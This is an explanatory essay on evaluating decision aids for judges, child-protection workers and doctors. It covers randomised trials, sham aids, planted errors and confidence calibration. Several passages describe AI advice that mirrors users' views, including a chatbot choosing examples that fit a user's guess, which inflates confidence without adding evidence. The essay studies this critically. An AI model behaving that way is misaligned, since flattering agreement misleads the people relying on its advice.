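Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, asked Dutch police officers where they would go to intercept suspects. After a robbery at a cash machine, for example, a mock AI recommended either a spot near the motorway, where experienced officers would expect the robbers to go, or a spot elsewhere. On a scale from 1 to 7, officers rated the trustworthiness of the expected recommendation 5.26 on average and the unexpected one 4.73. Adding an explanation made no statistically significant difference. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it.

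The officers may have been right to be selective. If robbers do usually flee by motorway, advice to wait elsewhere deserves less trust, and the scenarios had no correct answer against which to judge the officers' choices. The researchers also excluded a group that had received no recommendation from their analysis, so the results don't show how many officers changed their choice because of the advice. To separate prejudice from expertise, an evaluator needs cases with known outcomes, in which the advice is equally accurate whether or not it fits what users expect.

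Some evidence comes from real decisions. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites Albright's study of a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set a recommended default. Judges overrode the default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

### Showing the aid in randomly chosen cases

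In the simplest trial, a computer randomly determines for each case whether the user sees the aid's output. The aid produces an output either way, so the evaluator can measure how often users agree with advice they haven't seen and that can't have influenced them.

The researchers behind *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* ran such a trial of the bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total. Their counts show how often the judge required cash bail:

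| Score's recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Release without cash bail | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. The score therefore influenced some decisions, in both directions, and the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with the outcomes that cash bail hides. They couldn't calculate the judge's error rate in either group, but they could calculate the difference between the two. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge releases 750, of whom 600 return to court and 150 don't. With the score, the judge again releases 750, but 620 return and 130 don't. Nobody knows how many of all 1,000 defendants would have returned if released,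 but because the assignment was random, the number, N, should be about the same in both groups. The judge's errors are the released defendants who failed to return, plus those who had to post bail but would have returned anyway:

- Without the score: 150 + (N − 600) = N − 450
- With the score: 130 + (N − 620) = N − 490

N cancels out, so the score prevents about 40 errors per 1,000 cases. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

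In the real trial, the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, and following it every time would have led to more unnecessary bail. Even the best rule the researchers found for choosing when to show the score would have reduced errors in predicting new crimes by only about one percentage point. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge, so the result may not apply to other courts. But *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in court decisions, also concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

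Grimon and Mills obtained a better result in a trial with US child-protection workers, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In a randomly selected part of the trial's 4,681 cases, the workers could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted a child's risk of removal to foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in families whose score the workers could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated the same share of families with or without the score. Hospital admissions also did not depend on the workers' opinion of the family.

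The workers did not simply follow the score, and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so an evaluator who measured only agreement with the score would have missed the benefit. The score used only records that the workers could already open. Notes of their discussions suggest that it saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

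If a trial randomly assigns the aid by case, a doctor who sees it for half of her patients may apply what she learns from it to the others, which makes the aid look less useful than it is. Assigning the aid to whole wards avoids this, but the trial then needs more wards, because wards differ.

### The Epic sepsis model in use

Hospitals often compare results before and after they introduce an aid instead. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a 2026 study, did this for the Epic sepsis model in one US healthcare system. Doctors there could first see the score on 21 August 2024. The researchers used 86,884 earlier hospital encounters to model what would have happened without the score, then compared that with 14,254 encounters up to 26 December:

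| | Expected without the score | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stays | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Patients given antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

If the score caused the whole difference in deaths, it prevented about 87 in four months. The fall in antibiotic use is also encouraging, because a hospital could have reduced sepsis deaths by giving antibiotics more freely, including to far more patients who didn't have sepsis.

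But a one-third fall in deaths is a large effect for a score to have, and the two periods may not be comparable. The study includes about 195 encounters a day before the score appeared and 111 a day afterwards. Patient numbers in a health system don't normally fall by 40%, so the later period may cover different wards or different kinds of stay. It also includes less of the winter. Sepsis became rarer too, perhaps because early treatment prevented it or because the later patients were less ill to begin with. The statistical model can adjust for differences between the periods only if the records include them.

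The health system could have settled much of this by calculating the score in every ward and turning on the display in a few randomly chosen wards at a time. Even then, a fall in deaths would not prove that the score added information to the doctors' judgement, because an alert also makes somebody go and look at a patient, and random alerts might do some good that way.

### Adding a sham aid

A sham aid looks like the real one but can't add information. It can return the user's recorded view in the aid's usual format, or give an answer unrelated to the case. The easiest way to produce unrelated answers is to shuffle the real aid's outputs among the cases, which keeps each answer equally common. If the real aid gives reasons, the sham needs equally fluent ones.

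Experiments with fake AI systems show why comparing an aid with no aid isn't enough. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another. Those who believed an AI was helping them expected to do better, and still believed afterwards that they had, though they had received no help. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may be because good solvers expect more of themselves. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), participants performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance from it. An evaluator therefore can't remove the placebo effect by telling users to expect little from the aid.

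*What's the Difference?* comes close to a trial in which a sham aid repeats the user's view. Its 81 participants each diagnosed eight written cases, then heard scripted advice that supported or contradicted their choice regardless of the symptoms. They changed their diagnosis in 1.2% of cases after supportive advice and 45.7% after contradictory advice. Their confidence rose after supportive advice but barely changed after contradictory advice.

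The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the 45.7% is weak evidence that people were clinging to their first idea. Anyone who listens to advice will change their mind more often when it contradicts them. The confidence ratings are more revealing, because the supportive advice contained no independent judgement and still made people more confident. The researchers also cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which AI advice that mirrored a pathologist's wrong estimate reinforced the error.

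A full trial would record each user's decision and confidence before and after the advice. Here are invented results for four groups who each judge 1,000 cases, starting with 75% accuracy and 75% confidence:

| Group | Decisions changed | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look without an aid | 60 | 40 | 20 | 77% | 76% |
| Sham that repeats the user's view | 30 | 20 | 10 | 76% | 86% |
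| Sham with unrelated answers | 120 | 30 | 90 | 69% | 74% |
| Real aid | 150 | 105 | 45 | 81% | 84% |

The real aid seems to raise accuracy by six points, but two of those come from users thinking again, so the aid adds four. The sham that repeats users' own answers raises confidence more than the real aid does, so most of the reassurance in this example comes from agreement. The sham with unrelated answers shows how much trusting an uninformative aid would harm users. The trial comparing doctors who saw the AI's answer first with those who saw it second had no group that took a second look without AI, so its results can't separate the aid's effect from that of thinking again.

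A sham is unacceptable where it could hurt someone, so evaluators should use past cases or simulations and tell participants in advance that some advice may be false. For live decisions, Lee and colleagues found an ethical alternative in which no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse. They trained two equally accurate models on slightly different historical data to predict admission to a selective US university. The models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

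Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable of their two scores. The officers may have sensibly discounted a rough signal, or they may have largely ignored scores altogether. The trial can't show which, because every application came with a score. But the differences between the models had little effect on who got in, so a university would have no reason to pay more for one model than for the other.

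### Giving wrong advice on purpose

Random assignment shows the average effect of an aid, but not whether users can tell its good advice from its bad. An evaluator can measure this by planting errors in the advice for some cases and leaving it correct in others.

The trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, described earlier, did this with ChatGPT's advice on six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* also reports how often the doctors' leading diagnosis was right: 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% when the advice on three of the six cases contained errors. If the errors affected accuracy only in those three cases, accuracy there was about 29 points lower. Doctors could choose whether to consult the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show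 whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. A real aid may also make errors in far fewer than half of cases.

A user who ignores every recommendation will pass a test that contains only wrong advice. The evaluator should therefore compare how often users switch to correct advice with how often they switch to wrong advice. Take again the user who is right on 80% of questions and the aid that is right on 70%, with independent errors. In 1,000 questions they disagree on 380, and the aid is right on 140 of those:

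| How the user responds to disagreement | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 60% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice | 84 | 48 | 83.6% |
| Accepts 40% of both | 56 | 96 | 76.0% |

The same aid helps a user who can judge its advice and harms one who can't.

Reporting only the average change hides such losses. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students became more accurate on average after using AI. Of these, 65 improved and 26 got worse. Students whose accuracy didn't change rated the AI as less influential than either of these groups did. Users can therefore report that an aid changed their minds without knowing whether it helped.

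Users can learn to be more selective about advice when they get help judging it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors who received ChatGPT-5.1's advice, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The signals, which the researchers describe as a nudge, also supply new information when the light turns red on wrong advice. Giving some of the doctors random colours would have shown how much of the gain came from making them pause.

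### Checking confidence against accuracy

Suppose a doctor judges 1,000 cases before and after seeing an aid's output. She changes 20 decisions, correcting ten errors and making ten new ones, so her accuracy stays at 80%. Her average confidence rises from 80% to 90%. Her calibration, the match between how sure she is and how often she is right, is therefore worse. She expected 200 errors before seeing the output and expects only 100 afterward, but she makes 200 both times.

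A rise in confidence can be justified in individual cases. With the independent aid above, the user's confidence should rise to 90% when the aid agrees with her and fall to 63% when it disagrees. If she keeps all her answers, her average confidence across all cases should stay at 80%. For any user who was well calibrated at the start, a rise in average confidence without a rise in accuracy is therefore a warning sign.

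The Brier score measures the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If the doctor states the same confidence in every case, her score before the aid is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.160:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Independent aid, used correctly | 80% | 80% | 0.143 |
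| Aid that only reassures her | 80% | 90% | 0.170 |

A doctor who underestimates her risk of error keeps cases that she should refer to a specialist.

Evaluators should also report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. A doctor who is right 80% of the time could average 90% confidence by being 97.5% sure when she is right and 60% sure when she is wrong. She would be overconfident on average, but she could use her doubts to choose which cases to recheck.

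Batista and Griffiths measured confidence separately from success in their number-rule experiment. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the chatbot's examples fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points when the examples broke the guess but obeyed the rule. Of everyone given the second kind of example, 14.1% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the unmodified chatbot. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how confident people would have become alone.

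They explain mathematically how everyone can become surer while the group learns nothing. Suppose 100 people each give rule A a 60% chance and rule B a 40% chance. Sixty of them tell the chatbot they favour A, and 40 say B. The chatbot replies with an example typical of the stated rule. It shows example X to 80% of those who said A and 30% of those who said B, and example Y to everyone else. Rule A would itself produce X 80% of the time and rule B 30% of the time, so a person who treats the example as independent evidence raises the chance of A to 80% after seeing X and lowers it to 30% after seeing Y.

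| Stated rule | People | Belief in that rule before | Average belief in that rule after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% | 70% |
| B | 40 | 40% | 55% |

Both camps become more confident, but the average belief in A across all 100 people stays at 60%. It would be 60% whether A or B was true, because the chatbot chose its examples without regard to which was true.

The random number triples that helped participants most were chosen without regard to the participant's guess, but they all obeyed the true rule, so they provided real evidence. They were therefore not a sham in the sense used here, which would require triples chosen without regard to the rule as well.

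Outside such games, an evaluator may find it hard to separate users' confidence in the answer from their confidence in the aid. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied more on the AI's advice became more confident in both themselves and the AI, however confident they were at the start. The evaluator should ask users how likely the answer is to be right, since only that estimate can be checked against the outcome.

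### Reassurance, speed and record-keeping

An aid can be worth buying even if it never improves a decision. It may give a doctor who is right but hesitant the confidence to treat sooner or skip needless tests. It may also save her time, so she can see more patients, or write up her reasoning, so she has less paperwork. The seller should state which of these benefits it claims, and the hospital should measure each one directly instead of treating it as evidence that the aid provides a second opinion.

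To test whether reassurance is a real benefit, the hospital can count delays and unnecessary tests, and check whether doctors' confidence rose mainly when they were right. It should also compare the aid with a sham that repeats the doctor's view. If the sham reassures doctors just as well, the benefit doesn't depend on the aid's information about the patient. The hospital can then tell the doctors how the aid works and measure again. If the reassurance disappears once they learn that the aid was repeating their views, it was based on a misunderstanding.

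A hospital testing whether an aid saves time should decide before the trial how much accuracy it is willing to lose. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with the language model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in *What's the Difference?* took longer to decide after advice that contradicted them, so an aid that always agreed would look faster than one that caught mistakes. To rule out a drop of more than five percentage points from 80% accuracy, the hospital needs about 800 independent cases with the aid and 800 without. Ruling out a drop of more than two points takes about 5,000 of each.

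For documentation, the hospital can measure the time saved and have someone compare a sample of records with what the doctors saw and did. The record should state which reasons the doctor gave before she consulted the aid and which the aid wrote afterwards. Otherwise a colleague who reads it may count one opinion as two.
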